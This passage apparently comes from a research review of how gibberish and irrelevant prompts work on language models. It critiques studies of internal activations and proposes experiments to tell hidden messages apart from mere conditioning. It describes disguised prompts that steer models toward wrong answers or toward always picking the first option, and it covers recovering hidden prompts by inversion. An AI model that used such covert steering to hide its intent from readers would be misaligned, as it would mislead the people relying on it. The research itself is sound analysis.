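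The degraded-text reading does not explain the whole-word prompts well. In the substitute for the sentence about Bob's picture, some words relate to the original, such as "display", "colours" and "show". But a reader could not recover the sentence from the string, and these words are not the most influential ones. The prompt seems to work mostly by ending a sentence and supplying a name from a children's story. This fits the conditioning reading better, in which the string creates the right circumstances for a continuation without describing them. The task may have made this easy, because many different opening sentences can lead to much the same simple story.

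### Rare tokens

Melamed and colleagues compared the tokens in gibberish with the training text of two models, the story model and Pythia-1.4B. Most gibberish tokens were rarer in the training text than the tokens in natural prompts. Token frequencies were also more even in the gibberish. On a scale where 1 means every token occurs equally often, the gibberish prompts scored 0.90 for the story model and 0.93 for Pythia, compared with 0.71 and 0.80 for the original prompts.

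One hypothesis is that rare tokens have a stronger effect during the search because the model has had less training on them. Earlier researchers found that models can react strangely to such "glitch tokens". If this is how gibberish prompts work, they exploit gaps in training rather than a vocabulary the model learned.

But a search with no preference for natural text would return many rare tokens anyway, because most tokens in a large vocabulary are rare. Even random strings would contain many of them and use them evenly. To show that rare tokens have a special advantage, a study would have to find them more often in successful prompts than in random strings. Melamed and colleagues compared the gibberish only with natural prompts and the training text.

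### Separate pathways

A Transformer processes text in a series of layers, each containing thousands of units that respond to particular patterns. *Unnatural language processing* compares the units that different kinds of prompts activate in two base models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b. The models had to complete facts, such as which continent a place is in. One gibberish prompt for the continent task put "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" after the name of the place.

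The researchers used human-written prompts, five-token gibberish prompts and soft prompts made of five vectors. On the larger model, average accuracy was 29% with the human prompts, 46% with the gibberish and 58% with the soft prompts, although the gibberish had about 75 times the perplexity of the human prompts.

They compared two prompts for the same task by dividing the number of units both activated by the number at least one activated. If one prompt activates units 1, 2 and 3 and another activates units 3 and 4, they share one unit out of four, so the overlap is 25%. Prompts of the same kind overlapped by 33% to 66%, and prompts of different kinds by 13% to 26%. A simple classifier could also distinguish the kinds of prompt at every layer, even on tasks it had not seen in training. The paper concludes that the model has "fortuitously developed a distinct pathway to process unnatural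 language".

The low overlap could come from differences in wording. The human prompts for one task were close paraphrases that shared words, so they would be expected to activate many of the same units. The more alike two prompts of the same kind were, the more their activations overlapped. A human prompt and a gibberish prompt share few words, so their activations could overlap little even if the network processed both in the same way. A pathway that decoded a private vocabulary would be important for the message reading, but the low overlap alone doesn't show that there is one.

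The classifier generally distinguished gibberish from soft prompts more easily than from human prompts. The network's response to real tokens in a strange order therefore had something in common with its response to English, and the two were closer than the term "separate pathways" suggests. The overlap between kinds of prompt tended to be higher in the larger model, but with only two models this is weak evidence of a trend.

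The researchers also looked for units typical of one kind of prompt, then found the words in Wikipedia that activated those units most strongly. Units typical of human prompts responded to words such as "why", "really" and "noticed". In the smaller model, units typical of gibberish responded to programming terms such as "iterator" and "filename". The researchers tentatively concluded that only natural prompts activate a genuinely linguistic circuit.

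That conclusion rests on only four units in each model that met the criteria for being typical of gibberish, although the researchers say that looser criteria gave similar results. In the larger model, these units responded to many more regular words, including "early" and "complex". The method also excluded every unit that gibberish and human prompts both activated often, so it could not show how much those units contribute. The researchers say they do not explain how units for punctuation or code could help a model name the right continent.

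In the same paper, the researchers also repeated both searches on three untrained copies of OPT-1.3b with random weights. The gibberish prompts they found had zero accuracy in nearly all cases, and the soft prompts at best made the model repeat the most common answer. The effect of gibberish on these tasks therefore depends on what the model learned, as Genewein and colleagues' coin-flip experiments also suggested.

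Ordinary language can also express some of what soft prompts do. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained a model to describe soft prompts in fluent English. Used as prompts, these descriptions kept an average of 32% of the soft prompts' performance. We can't tell from this figure whether the other 68% is impossible to put into words or the model missed it.

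### Any two prompts differ inside

Different internal states do not by themselves show that a model reads two prompts in different languages. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that two different prompts almost certainly produce different vectors at the last position of a standard Transformer. This holds for two English paraphrases as well as for an English prompt and a gibberish one.

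In outline, the proof considers the squared distance between the vectors for two prompts $s$ and $s'$ as a function of the network's parameters $\theta$:

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

This function is real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of parameter values with zero volume. One can easily construct a network that gives the two prompts different vectors, so the function is not zero everywhere. Random starting parameters therefore have zero probability of making the vectors coincide, and Nikolaou and colleagues proved that ordinary training preserves this property. They also found no coinciding vectors in billions of comparisons on six language models.

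The theorem doesn't determine how far apart the vectors are, so the size and pattern of a difference can still be informative. But interpreting them requires comparing the prompt with others, such as readable paraphrases, damaged English and random tokens.

### Classifiers and their controls

At each layer, Melamed and colleagues took the vector at a prompt's last token and picked out the components whose averages differed most between gibberish and natural prompts. A classifier that used only a few of these components distinguished the two kinds of prompt with high accuracy, but its accuracy was close to chance when distinguishing one set of natural prompts from another.

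More surprisingly, it was also close to chance at distinguishing natural prompts from "randomly generated" ones. If this result is right, gibberish has some internal property that random strings lack, and the classifier for gibberish was detecting more than unusual input. That would be the paper's most interesting evidence for something like a private code.

However, the result is hard to believe if the random prompts were strings of random tokens. Natural prompts often end with a full stop and random strings usually don't, so a classifier that reads the vector at the last token should be able to tell them apart by that difference alone. Unless the random prompts resembled natural text, the comparison needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The last token may also explain part of the success with gibberish, since strings that end in "?)." or "$)," are easy to recognize by their punctuation.

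Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, damaged English questions by deleting, replacing or misspelling words, or by inserting irrelevant sentences, and gave the results to five assistant models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. A simple classifier could tell from the earliest layers whether a prompt was damaged, with scores from 0.96 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Misspelled English is not a private language, so clear separation inside the network does not show that a gibberish prompt is written in one. We should expect such separation for any sufficiently unusual input.

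Garg and Beck also traced how models recover from the damage. They ran a damaged prompt through the network and replaced the vector at a chosen layer and position with the one from the undamaged prompt. If this substantially changed the model's confidence in the right answer, that position mattered at that layer. The damaged words mattered most in the early layers. Deeper in the network, the undamaged words mattered most, and finally the last position, where the model makes its prediction.

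The same shift occurred in a small network trained only on clean number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. The network still predicted the next number correctly about half the time when 40% of the numbers were wrong. When it succeeded, its vector at the last position stayed close to the one for the clean sequence, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction). When it failed, the similarity fell to about 0.40 by the last layer.

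A network can thus combine surviving evidence and ignore damage without special training or code for damaged text. This makes the mechanism in the degraded-text reading more plausible, but Garg and Beck did not test gibberish prompts. Their damaged questions also came with intact answer choices or a reading passage that still contained the answer, so they were much easier to interpret than a string like "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect".

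### Removing the distinctive features

If the model processed gibberish through a separate channel, blocking that channel should disrupt its predictions for gibberish much more than for natural prompts. Melamed and colleagues tested this one layer at a time by zeroing the components that best distinguished the two kinds of prompt. They then counted how many of the model's ten most probable next tokens stayed the same. They had expected predictions for gibberish to change more, because gibberish is more sensitive to changes in its tokens.

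Removing these components changed the predictions more than removing random components did. But in most layers of most models, the effect was about the same on gibberish as on natural prompts. The components therefore matter to the network in general and do not seem to be specific to gibberish.

This is better evidence against a separate channel than the classifiers are for one, because it measures what the network depends on, while the classifiers only show what an observer can detect. It isn't decisive, because the method favors components with large values, which may be important for every kind of text. A code spread across many components could also still work after a few are removed, and later layers may compensate for damage to an earlier one.

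### From layer to layer

Melamed and colleagues also compared how the model processed each gibberish prompt and its natural counterpart. At every layer, they converted the vector at the last position into next-token probabilities, as if that layer were the final one. The KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities measures how much the model's provisional predictions differ at that layer.

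In assistant models, the predictions were similar in the early layers, gradually diverged in the middle layers and became similar again in the last few. In base models, they tended to differ from the beginning but also converged sharply near the end.

The early difference between assistants and base models may arise because their inputs end differently. In the first layers, the vector at a position depends heavily on the token in that position. If an assistant's input ends with the same formatting tokens after every request, the vectors at the last position for a natural prompt and its gibberish substitute will start out alike, whatever the prompts contain. A base model's input ends with the prompt itself, and the two prompts often end with different tokens.

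Because the search selected the gibberish for producing similar output, the predictions have to be fairly close by the end of the network. The experiment shows that they become close only late. If the model first translated both prompts into a common representation of the request and then worked out a reply, one might expect them to become alike earlier and stay alike. The results look more like the model reaching the same output in different ways than like it finding the same meaning in both prompts.

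Even this is only suggestive, because the provisional predictions are an imperfect guide to what a middle layer represents. Two vectors could contain the same information about star formation and still give different results when converted into next-token probabilities too early. Readable paraphrases might also diverge in the middle layers and converge at the end, so without a comparison to them, it isn't clear that the pattern has anything to do with gibberish.

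### Looking for recognizable features

Overlaps and classifiers can show that activations differ, but not what they represent. One way to investigate that is with a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that learns to express a model's internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features respond to a recognizable subject or pattern, so in principle a sparse autoencoder could show whether "bundcules" activates a feature for astronomy, one for misspelled English, or nothing in particular.

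Cardoso and colleagues work in the opposite direction, starting with a feature in Gemma 2 2B and searching for a short prompt that activates it strongly. They do this partly because a feature's best examples in ordinary text can be misleading. If a subject and a language always occur together in those examples, it is hard to tell which one the feature responds to, but a search can separate them. The resulting strings show what activates a chosen feature, but not which features lead a model to explain star formation when given a gibberish prompt.

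Features that appear to match could also be misleading. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) finds that many features that distinguish reasoning from other text are better explained as detecting words that often accompany reasoning. Similarly, a feature that responds to both a request about stars and its gibberish substitute might only be detecting the word "stars" in both. The match would be evidence of content in the unreadable part only if it remained after someone removed that word.

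## Readable prompts that have nothing to do with the task

A readable prompt can work for no obvious reason. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for ordinary English instructions that seem unrelated to a task but make a model better at it. One of their prompts for school arithmetic describes the model as an archivist who burns a scroll until a single charred symbol is left. With prompts like this, Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, solved 92% of the problems, compared with 83% when it was prompted to reason step by step.

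Gibberish could contain a hidden message, but the archivist prompt is plainly readable and is about scrolls. If it still improves arithmetic, then a prompt can change what a model does without containing instructions for the task, and gibberish doesn't need hidden content to have an effect. The story might just make a certain style of answer more probable, on the view that prompting is inference. This is a good argument for the conditioning reading, provided that the prompts are irrelevant to the task and the comparison is fair.

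### The search and its results

The search is black-box, meaning it uses only a model's answers, not its weights or probabilities. A generator model writes 24 candidate prompts, with instructions to avoid the task's subject. A program then rejects any candidate that contains a banned word, which for mathematics includes "calculate", "number" and "proof". The five candidates that score best on training questions go back to the generator, which writes 24 variations on them. After three rounds, there are about 96 candidates. The winner is the one that scores best on a second set of questions, and its reported score comes from a third set.

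Batorski and colleagues used seven benchmarks, covering school arithmetic, harder mathematics, medicine, science, murder mysteries and general knowledge. They compared the winners with seven hand-written prompting methods and with PromptWizard, an optimizer that is given information about the task. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Irrelevant prompts | PromptWizard | Step-by-step prompt | Best hand-written method |
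|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 42.7 | 39.6 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.7 | 34.1 | 35.9 | 37.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 57.8 | 58.1 | 49.4 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 73.2 | 68.0 | 59.8 | 60.1 |

Only on the largest model did the irrelevant prompts beat every alternative. On each of the others, at least one alternative did slightly better.

### A limit on the length of replies

The large gain on Qwen3.5-27B may simply come from shorter replies. The experiments capped replies at 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, and a model that reasons step by step can easily hit that limit before it gives an answer. The archivist prompt may avoid this because it includes the instruction "Keep your words minimal and heavy."

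The model card for Qwen3.5-27B, which reasons at length by default, reports 86.1% on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro and 85.5% on a selection from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In Batorski and colleagues' tests, the step-by-step prompt scored 42% and 33% on these benchmarks, and the irrelevant prompts scored 67% and 54%. Guessing on GPQA gives 25%. It seems very likely that the step-by-step prompt lost many correct answers because of the cap. On easy science questions, which need little reasoning, both kinds of prompt scored 96%, although a score that high leaves little room for improvement.

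The limit on reply length may not explain the whole gain. One prompt for the harder mathematics problems asks Qwen3.5-27B to describe a candlelit scriptorium and doesn't ask for brevity. Prompts for that benchmark averaged 46%, against 33% for the step-by-step prompt. The paper doesn't report how many replies hit the limit, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain would remain if the limit were higher.

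Batorski and colleagues also searched for a single prompt to use on all seven benchmarks. On Qwen3.5-27B, it scored 73.3%, matching the specialized prompts. It instructs the model to remove "all conversational elements, context, and justification" and to output only an option label or a value. This prompt is relevant to the tasks because it gives clear instructions about how to answer.

### Banned words and disguised ideas

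The filters ban words, but a prompt can still express an idea by analogy. In the winning GPQA prompt for Qwen3.5-27B, four tiles fall into a tray, only one fits the empty slot, and the model has to place that tile and give its letter. Replacing "tile" with "answer" gives a normal instruction for a multiple-choice test. In their analysis of another prompt, about a librarian, Batorski and colleagues explain that the four catalog cards stand for the four answer options.

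They checked for relevance by comparing vectors for the prompts with vectors for descriptions of the tasks. The irrelevant prompts were about as far from the tasks as random text like a request for a note on restoring a lighthouse lens. This confirms that the subject matter is different. But the tile story is structured like a multiple-choice question, and a comparison of averaged vectors could easily miss that.

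The prompts are less well disguised in the steering experiments, which aimed to produce a particular kind of answer, right or wrong. Some prompts were meant to make a model always choose the first option. With these prompts, Qwen3.5-27B did so on 99.7% of GPQA questions, compared with 92.2% for the plain command "Always pick the first answer". On the easy science questions, OLMo-3-7B chose the first option 74% of the time with the disguised prompts and 24% with the command.

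However, the generator's instructions stated this goal and suggested phrases such as "the initial path is the only path". One resulting prompt describes the first breath in a cold cave and adds that, in a sequence of options, "the first one is the only presence felt". Most people would take this as a hint to choose the first option, and the models may have been responding to the same ordinary meaning.

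A model could also respond to such a theme without treating it as an instruction. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) found that irrelevant details in a prompt pull the output toward things associated with them, and observed this "semantic leakage" in 13 models. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) cites a later finding by Smilga that larger models show more of it. This effect would be a form of conditioning, but one that works through the familiar associations of words.

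The attempts to steer arithmetic answers were less successful. The prompt for even numbers asks for "harmonic doubling", and the one for primes asks for something that cannot be "split into smaller pieces". The table shows how often Qwen3.5-27B gave the desired kind of number.

| Desired answer | Plain command | Disguised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Even number | 89.5% | 68.9% |
| Prime number | 65.7% | 15.4% |
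| Number below 10 | 78.0% | 18.3% |

On the two smallest models, the disguised prompts beat the plain commands by 1 to 8 points. But Batorski and colleagues don't report how often the models give the answers the prompts were meant to produce when the prompt is neutral. With the disguised prompts for primes, all four models gave primes between 14.4% and 15.4% of the time. We would expect such similar figures if the prompts did nothing and about 15% of the models' usual answers were prime.

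The missing base rate also makes it hard to judge the prompts meant to produce wrong answers. With these prompts, the models got 72% to 81% of GPQA questions wrong, while random guessing would get 75% wrong. The effect is clear on the easy science questions, where Qwen3.5-27B's error rate rose from about 4% to 81%. But the published example tells the model to select the option that "feels like a mistake in the weave", so a prompt relevant to the task could explain this effect too.

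### Moving the prompts to other tasks and models

Batorski and colleagues conclude that most of these prompts depend on quirks of a particular model and benchmark. They tested prompts found for OLMo-3-7B with a different benchmark or model. The prompts for medical questions scored 14% on school arithmetic, compared with 90% for OLMo's own arithmetic prompts, and on Qwen3.5-0.8B they scored 0.1%.

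A format mismatch could explain these failures. The published prompts for other multiple-choice tests include an instruction to finish with an option letter, and the medical ones probably do too. An arithmetic problem has no options, so a letter is always wrong. OLMo's prompts kept nearly all their effect in one direction between the two mathematics benchmarks, which share a format (37.6% against 38.7%).

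Some prompts transferred between models better than others. OLMo's medical prompts did only about two points worse on the two smaller models than those models' own prompts. Its arithmetic prompts did 15 points worse on Qwen3.5-0.8B, which is better evidence that some of the effect is specific to one model.

### Prompts made mostly of nonsense

In another variant, the generator wrote prompts that were supposed to be at least 65% nonsense tokens. One example mixes strings such as "b9#yk-w3" with the phrases "Pick the mark", "One char" and "Do not write more". The table gives accuracy on GPQA, where one question is worth about 1.1 points.

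| Model | Mostly nonsense | Readable irrelevant prompt | Best hand-written method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 29.3% | 32.2% | 36.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.3% | 31.9% | 40.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 35.6% | 33.3% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 55.2% | 54.4% | 41.1% |

(The paper's own comparison gives lower figures for the best hand-written methods on Llama and OLMo, but its main results include these higher ones.)

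On Qwen3.5-27B, the nonsense did as well as the stories, so the content of the stories probably contributed little. Both kinds of prompt ask for a short answer in a fixed format, which may be why they helped. The nonsense prompts differ from the unreadable prompts found by token-by-token search, because a model wrote them and deliberately left some English in. Those English phrases could account for all of the benefit, as the degraded-text reading would suggest. Deleting the nonsense and keeping the phrases would test this.

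The nonsense made Qwen3.5-27B choose the first option 56.7% of the time, down from 99.7%. Batorski and colleagues infer that steering this specific requires a coherent narrative. If so, the most impressive steering result depends on what the prompt means, so it is weaker evidence that meaning is unnecessary.

### Cleaner cases of irrelevant text

Some other experiments use text that is much harder to interpret as a disguised instruction. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) reports that inserting meaningless tokens between the system prompt and the question improved mathematics scores. Placing the tokens anywhere else removed the gain, and placing them at the end of the input made the model repeat them and score zero.

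In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Qwen3-235B multiplied four-digit numbers after irrelevant filler. With ten worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy was 90.6% without filler. Fibonacci numbers raised this by 1.5%, while the names of animals, fruits or colors reduced it to almost zero. Extra computation before the answer would not by itself explain why the kind of filler matters so much, though it might be one way filler helps. A list of fruit doesn't tell a model to multiply badly, even in code, so this result supports the conditioning reading better than the archivist example does.

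In *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, Velmurugan (2026) told models that they loved a certain number, then asked them to name their favorite animal. In Llama models, the numbers that became more probable after a prompt about loving an animal, such as owls, also tended to make that animal a more probable answer. The link was weak, with an average correlation of 0.11 in the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.08 in the 70-billion one, and it was slightly negative in two small Qwen models. Irrelevant text can therefore shift a model's predictions, but these shifts are far smaller than the steering effects in *Spurious Prompts*.

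### When the question makes the task obvious

Studies since 2021 have found that models can do well with irrelevant instructions. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, had models judge whether one sentence follows from another. Given some training examples, models learned as fast with a remark about boiling bonito flakes between the sentences as with a proper instruction. Only T0++ clearly distinguished all the kinds of prompt, and only without examples. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found that putting random labels on the worked examples in a prompt usually lowered scores by at most five points. The examples mainly helped by showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the format. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*,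 gave the sentence task to people, who also ignored irrelevant remarks and did the obvious task. When an instruction asked for a different task, people followed it and most models did not, but GPT-4, the newest model tested, behaved more like people.

A school arithmetic problem also makes the task obvious, so a model that solves it after reading about a burning scroll may be ignoring the scroll. Showing that the scroll helps requires a comparison with a neutral prompt that contains only the formatting instruction. Batorski and colleagues report such a comparison only for the murder mysteries on Qwen3.5-0.8B. The formatting instruction alone left accuracy close to chance, and adding a duty, a tone of voice and a role raised it substantially. Some of that gain might come from a disguised instruction, since the duty in the librarian prompt is to file the single card that matches.

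### What a matched control would need

Choosing the best of many candidates can produce a large gain whatever the candidates are. Lu and colleagues measured this on nine classification tasks. With GPT-2 Large, the average accuracy was:

- 46.9% with a random string that nobody had selected
- 50.5% with "Answer:"
- 62.3% with the best of 160 random strings
- 62.8% with the best of 160 coherent but irrelevant phrases
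- 63.6% with the best of 160 phrases written after seeing examples of the task

Selecting among random strings added about 15 points, while coherence and relevance together added just over one point. The hand-written prompts in *Spurious Prompts* did not have the benefit of selection.

Choosing a prompt by its score can also mislead when there are few test questions. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (Battle and Gollapudi, 2024) describes an optimizer whose best arithmetic prompt for Llama2-70B imitated a *Star Trek* captain's log. With that prompt, the model scored 66% on the 50 questions used to find it, but 52% on 50 others. With no system message, it scored 60% on those other questions. Batorski and colleagues tested on separate questions, which avoids this problem, but some of their test sets were also small. Judging from the scores, they used only 50 murder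 mysteries, so each answer changed the score by two percentage points.

A matched control would run the same search, with the same number of candidates and the same formatting instruction, on texts that contain no analogy to choosing an answer. Batorski and colleagues had suitable texts, such as the one about the lighthouse lens, but used them only to measure similarity. The experiment would also run the search on openly relevant instructions of similar length. To catch disguised ideas that a word filter misses, people who see only a prompt could guess what it is meant to make a model do. Every condition would need a neutral prompt for comparison and enough room for the model to finish its answer. If the lighthouse texts did as well as the tiles and scrolls, and both beat the neutral prompt, disguised instructions could not explain the gain.

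## Experiments that would separate the two readings

Suppose a gibberish string gave every reply the same probability as the prompt "Describe the star formation process" does. The model might have decoded the string as that request, or the string might only make those replies likely. Both readings predict the same outputs for that string, and they differ only on what happens when someone changes the string, asks a different question or alters the model's internal state.

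*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and Morris, 2025) recovers hidden prompts from the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens. On one test set, this raised the share of prompts recovered exactly from 17% to 60%. *PTP* reports that an earlier method, which uses only the text of replies, mostly recovers prompts with a similar meaning, not the exact wording. A recovery program trained on natural prompts could therefore provide a very strict test of how well a gibberish string matches its original. But any string that produced the same outputs would pass, regardless of how it produced them.

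Several of the seven tests below borrow from research on compositional generalization, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) proposes separate tests for the components of this ability. One is systematicity, which *Evaluating Morphological Compositional Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) illustrates with "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". Two others are productivity, which means handling longer combinations than those in training, and substitutivity, which means handling synonyms.

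### 1. Moving a piece to another string

An experimenter could start with a gibberish string that produces birds and delete tokens to find the shortest piece whose removal makes the birds disappear. The next step would be to put that piece into 100 strings for unrelated requests, each time replacing filler of the same length. On the message reading, most of the results should include birds, in a role that fits the rest of the request, whereas on the conditioning reading, the piece should rarely work outside its original string.

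Inserting unreadable pieces from strings on other subjects would show how often birds appear anyway. Inserting the word "bird" would show the highest success rate to expect, since any insertion can break a fragile string. If "bird" produces birds in only 30 of the 100 strings, 25 is a good result for an unreadable piece. People must also be unable to connect the piece with birds, or the degraded-text reading would predict success too.

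The experimenter may have mistranslated the piece. *The paradox of the compositionality of natural language* (2021) suggests a solution, since it scores translation systems on whether they treat a phrase consistently in different contexts rather than on whether they translate it correctly. Similarly, people who don't know the hypothesis could describe what the piece changed in each string. If it always added something that flies, its content would be stable even if the experimenter had expected birds.

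The "birds eating bugs" pictures had none of these controls. Rakotonirina and colleagues put ordinary words into gibberish and found that the words had a weak tendency to keep their meaning, but nobody seems to have moved an unreadable piece of one prompt into another.

Partial success is likely even if models can use such pieces. Hewitt and colleagues trained five of their invented words in a single wording of a request. In that wording, the words on average closed the whole gap between the model's usual behavior and the desired behavior. They closed 75% of the gap in other wordings and 52% in requests that involved two invented words. After training on a range of wordings, these figures rose to 96% and 76%. A fair search for a movable piece would therefore score each candidate in perhaps 20 contexts at once and then test it in 20 new ones.

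### 2. Who bit whom

"The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same words, so a model that only picks out keywords can't tell them apart. To test whether gibberish can convey the difference, an experimenter could search for 100 strings for each sentence that make a model reproduce it. Every string would contain "dog", "bit" and "man" once each, and the rest would be unreadable. Half the strings in each set would have the order "bit dog man" and half "bit man dog", so the order of the keywords wouldn't indicate which sentence the model should produce.

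The experimenter then shows the model each string and asks, in separate conversations, "Who did the biting?" and "Who was bitten?" The table gives the percentage of answers that name the man. The numbers are invented.

| Invented pattern | Dog bit man: who bit? | Dog bit man: who was bitten? | Man bit dog: who bit? | Man bit dog: who was bitten? | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 95 | 85 | 15 | 90% |
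| B | 5 | 20 | 80 | 95 | 50% |
| C | 10 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 50% |

Pattern A would support the message reading. The readable words are the same in both sets, so the model would have to get the information about who did what from the unreadable fragments.

Pattern B would support the conditioning reading. In it, strings for "The man bit the dog" make the model say "man" whatever the question is, perhaps because the search favored fragments that make a sentence starting with "The man" more likely. Someone who asked only who did the biting would find 95% and 80% of the answers correct and conclude that the strings conveyed the roles.

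In pattern C, the model gives the same answers for both sentences and relies on the fact that dogs bite people more often than people bite dogs. The strings convey only the keywords or the topic. To test whether damaged English can also convey who bit whom, researchers could repeat the search and allow it to vary the order of the keywords. If the results change from C to A, ordinary word order was conveying those roles, as the degraded-text reading predicts.

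Even pattern A could have another explanation. The fragment might be a remnant of real grammar, such as the German "von" ("by"), so the search should exclude such words. A stronger check is to move the fragment that seems to mark the man as the biter into a string for "The lawyer saved the author". If the fragment reverses who saved whom, it would be working like a piece of grammar in a private code.

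The lawyer sentence comes from *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025). It suits the test better than dogs and men because either person could plausibly save the other. Denning and colleagues compared four models' internal vectors for such sentences. The vector for "The lawyer saved the author" was closer to that for "The author saved the lawyer" than to that for "The author was saved by the lawyer", although people judged the passive version to be more similar. Comparing vectors would be a poor way to run this test, since it can miss who did what to whom even in plain English. Asking questions is better, as long as the readable sentences go through the same procedure.

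The same test could be run on an image model. *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) gave DALL-E 3 prompts such as "a tiger chasing a rabbit", along with reversed versions, and had people judge whether the pictures matched. For gibberish prompts, the judges would instead say who is chasing whom in each picture, without seeing the prompt.

A similar experiment could test negation. For "The dog did not bite the man", the search would exclude "not" and its equivalents in other languages. The questions would be "Did the dog bite the man?" and "Did the man avoid a bite?", because a string that merely makes "no" more likely would produce the right answer to the first but the wrong answer to the second. Hewitt and colleagues tested "not" with their invented words and reported a score of 76% for words trained without it. But they calculated the score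 by subtracting the word's remaining effect from 100%, so a word that had no effect next to "not" would have scored 100%.

No study seems to have tried role reversal or negation on gibberish prompts. Computing time is not the main obstacle. Rakotonirina and colleagues used about 600 hours of processor time to find 2,473 strings for a model with 1.4 billion parameters. At that rate, 200 strings would take about 50 hours, although a larger model and a more restricted search would take longer.

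### 3. Asking about something the search did not score

The search that produced the star-formation string scored only the replies to the request, so a good test is whether the model can restate the request in ordinary language. An experimenter could give the model the string with an instruction in English, such as "Translate the request above into French, but do not carry it out." The model must translate the request before it explains star formation, because afterwards it could infer the request from its own reply.

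The original requests should come in groups of four on the same subject, so that the topic alone doesn't identify the right one. A group might ask the model to describe star formation, list three of its stages, write a poem about it, and explain why it slows down. A model that recovers only the topic will pick the right request 25% of the time. The conditioning reading predicts a score close to that, while the message reading predicts one well above it, even for strings in which people can't identify the request.

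Duan and colleagues have come closest to this test. They asked new questions, but about content that their search had already scored, because it measured how well a model could reproduce the whole passage. A harder test would leave a detail out of the scoring. Success would be remarkable, but failure would be weak evidence, because the search doesn't select for details that don't affect the score.

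The study also had no human comparison. Zhu and colleagues included one in their work on text that models compressed on request. University students answered questions about each passage less accurately from the compressed text than from the original, while Gemini 3.1 Pro remained accurate. The model that compressed the passage never saw the questions.

A model's description of a string also needs checking, because it can reflect where the search started. Hewitt and colleagues trained one invented word to make Gemma overuse "like", starting from the vector for "single". When they asked Gemma for synonyms of the invented word, it gave "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". These are close in meaning to "single", and none of them closed more than 2% of the gap.

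### 4. Removing every surviving word

This test repeats the search without the original's words, their synonyms, translations and recognizable fragments. A list of excluded tokens will always miss some, so people should also check the finished strings. The experimenters give readers a dictionary and ten passages and ask which passage each string came from. They keep only the strings that readers match correctly no more than 10% of the time, the rate for guessing, and then ask the model questions about the passages.

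If the model still answers correctly, the degraded-text reading fails for those strings and the message reading gains strong support. If it gets only the general subject right, the strings probably work through faint associations. A second search should exclude an equally long list of unrelated words, to measure how much harm a smaller vocabulary does by itself.

Duan and colleagues got much worse results when they barred the original words, but their search may have been too weak. One way to check a search is to plant invented words like Hewitt and colleagues' in the model and see whether the search finds them. If it can't assemble a message from the planted words, its failure to find a natural code is little evidence that none exists.

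### 5. Encoding random facts

Ordinary passages are partly predictable, so an experiment could use random facts instead. An experimenter could randomly assign one of 16 colors to each of several numbered boxes, then search for a 20-token string from which a model can reproduce the list. The experimenter would then ask the model about individual boxes. Guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

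Each box adds four bits, since $2^4 = 16$. A string of 20 tokens can hold at most about 300 bits, or 75 boxes, but plain English needs about one token per color and runs out at 20 boxes. The readings therefore predict different curves as the number of boxes grows:

- **Message reading:** Accuracy stays high up to the capacity of the code, and longer strings hold more boxes.
- **Degraded-text reading:** Accuracy depends on recognizable color words and falls steeply by about 20 boxes.
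- **Conditioning reading:** Accuracy stays near 6% throughout.

High accuracy at 40 boxes would show that the string is denser than a list of English words, as long as it doesn't use abbreviations such as "RG" for red and green. But a private code might be no denser than English. With 20 boxes or fewer, the test can distinguish such a code from damaged English only if the search also excludes color words.

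The failed searches for prompts that produce random tokens are related, but they required the model to recite text rather than answer questions about it. Zhu and colleagues report almost no loss of meaning in passages compressed to 28% of their length, but the passages were ordinary documents, which a model can partly fill in by guessing.

### 6. Swapping internal states

In an interchange intervention, as *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes it, the experimenter runs the model on two inputs, a base and a source, and replaces an internal state from the base with the corresponding one from the source. Garg and Beck used this kind of swap to trace how models recover from damaged questions.

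One experiment is to swap the model's internal states between a gibberish prompt and its natural counterpart at each layer. If the replies break down, the model represents the two prompts in incompatible ways at that layer. Unchanged replies would be ambiguous, because the two prompts already lead to much the same replies, so a swap that transfers the whole request would look the same as one that transfers nothing.

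A third prompt solves this problem. The base is "Write a poem about volcanoes." and the source is the gibberish string for star formation. The experimenter transplants only the part of the state that represents the subject. If the model then writes a poem about stars, the gibberish has supplied a subject that the model can use in a different task.

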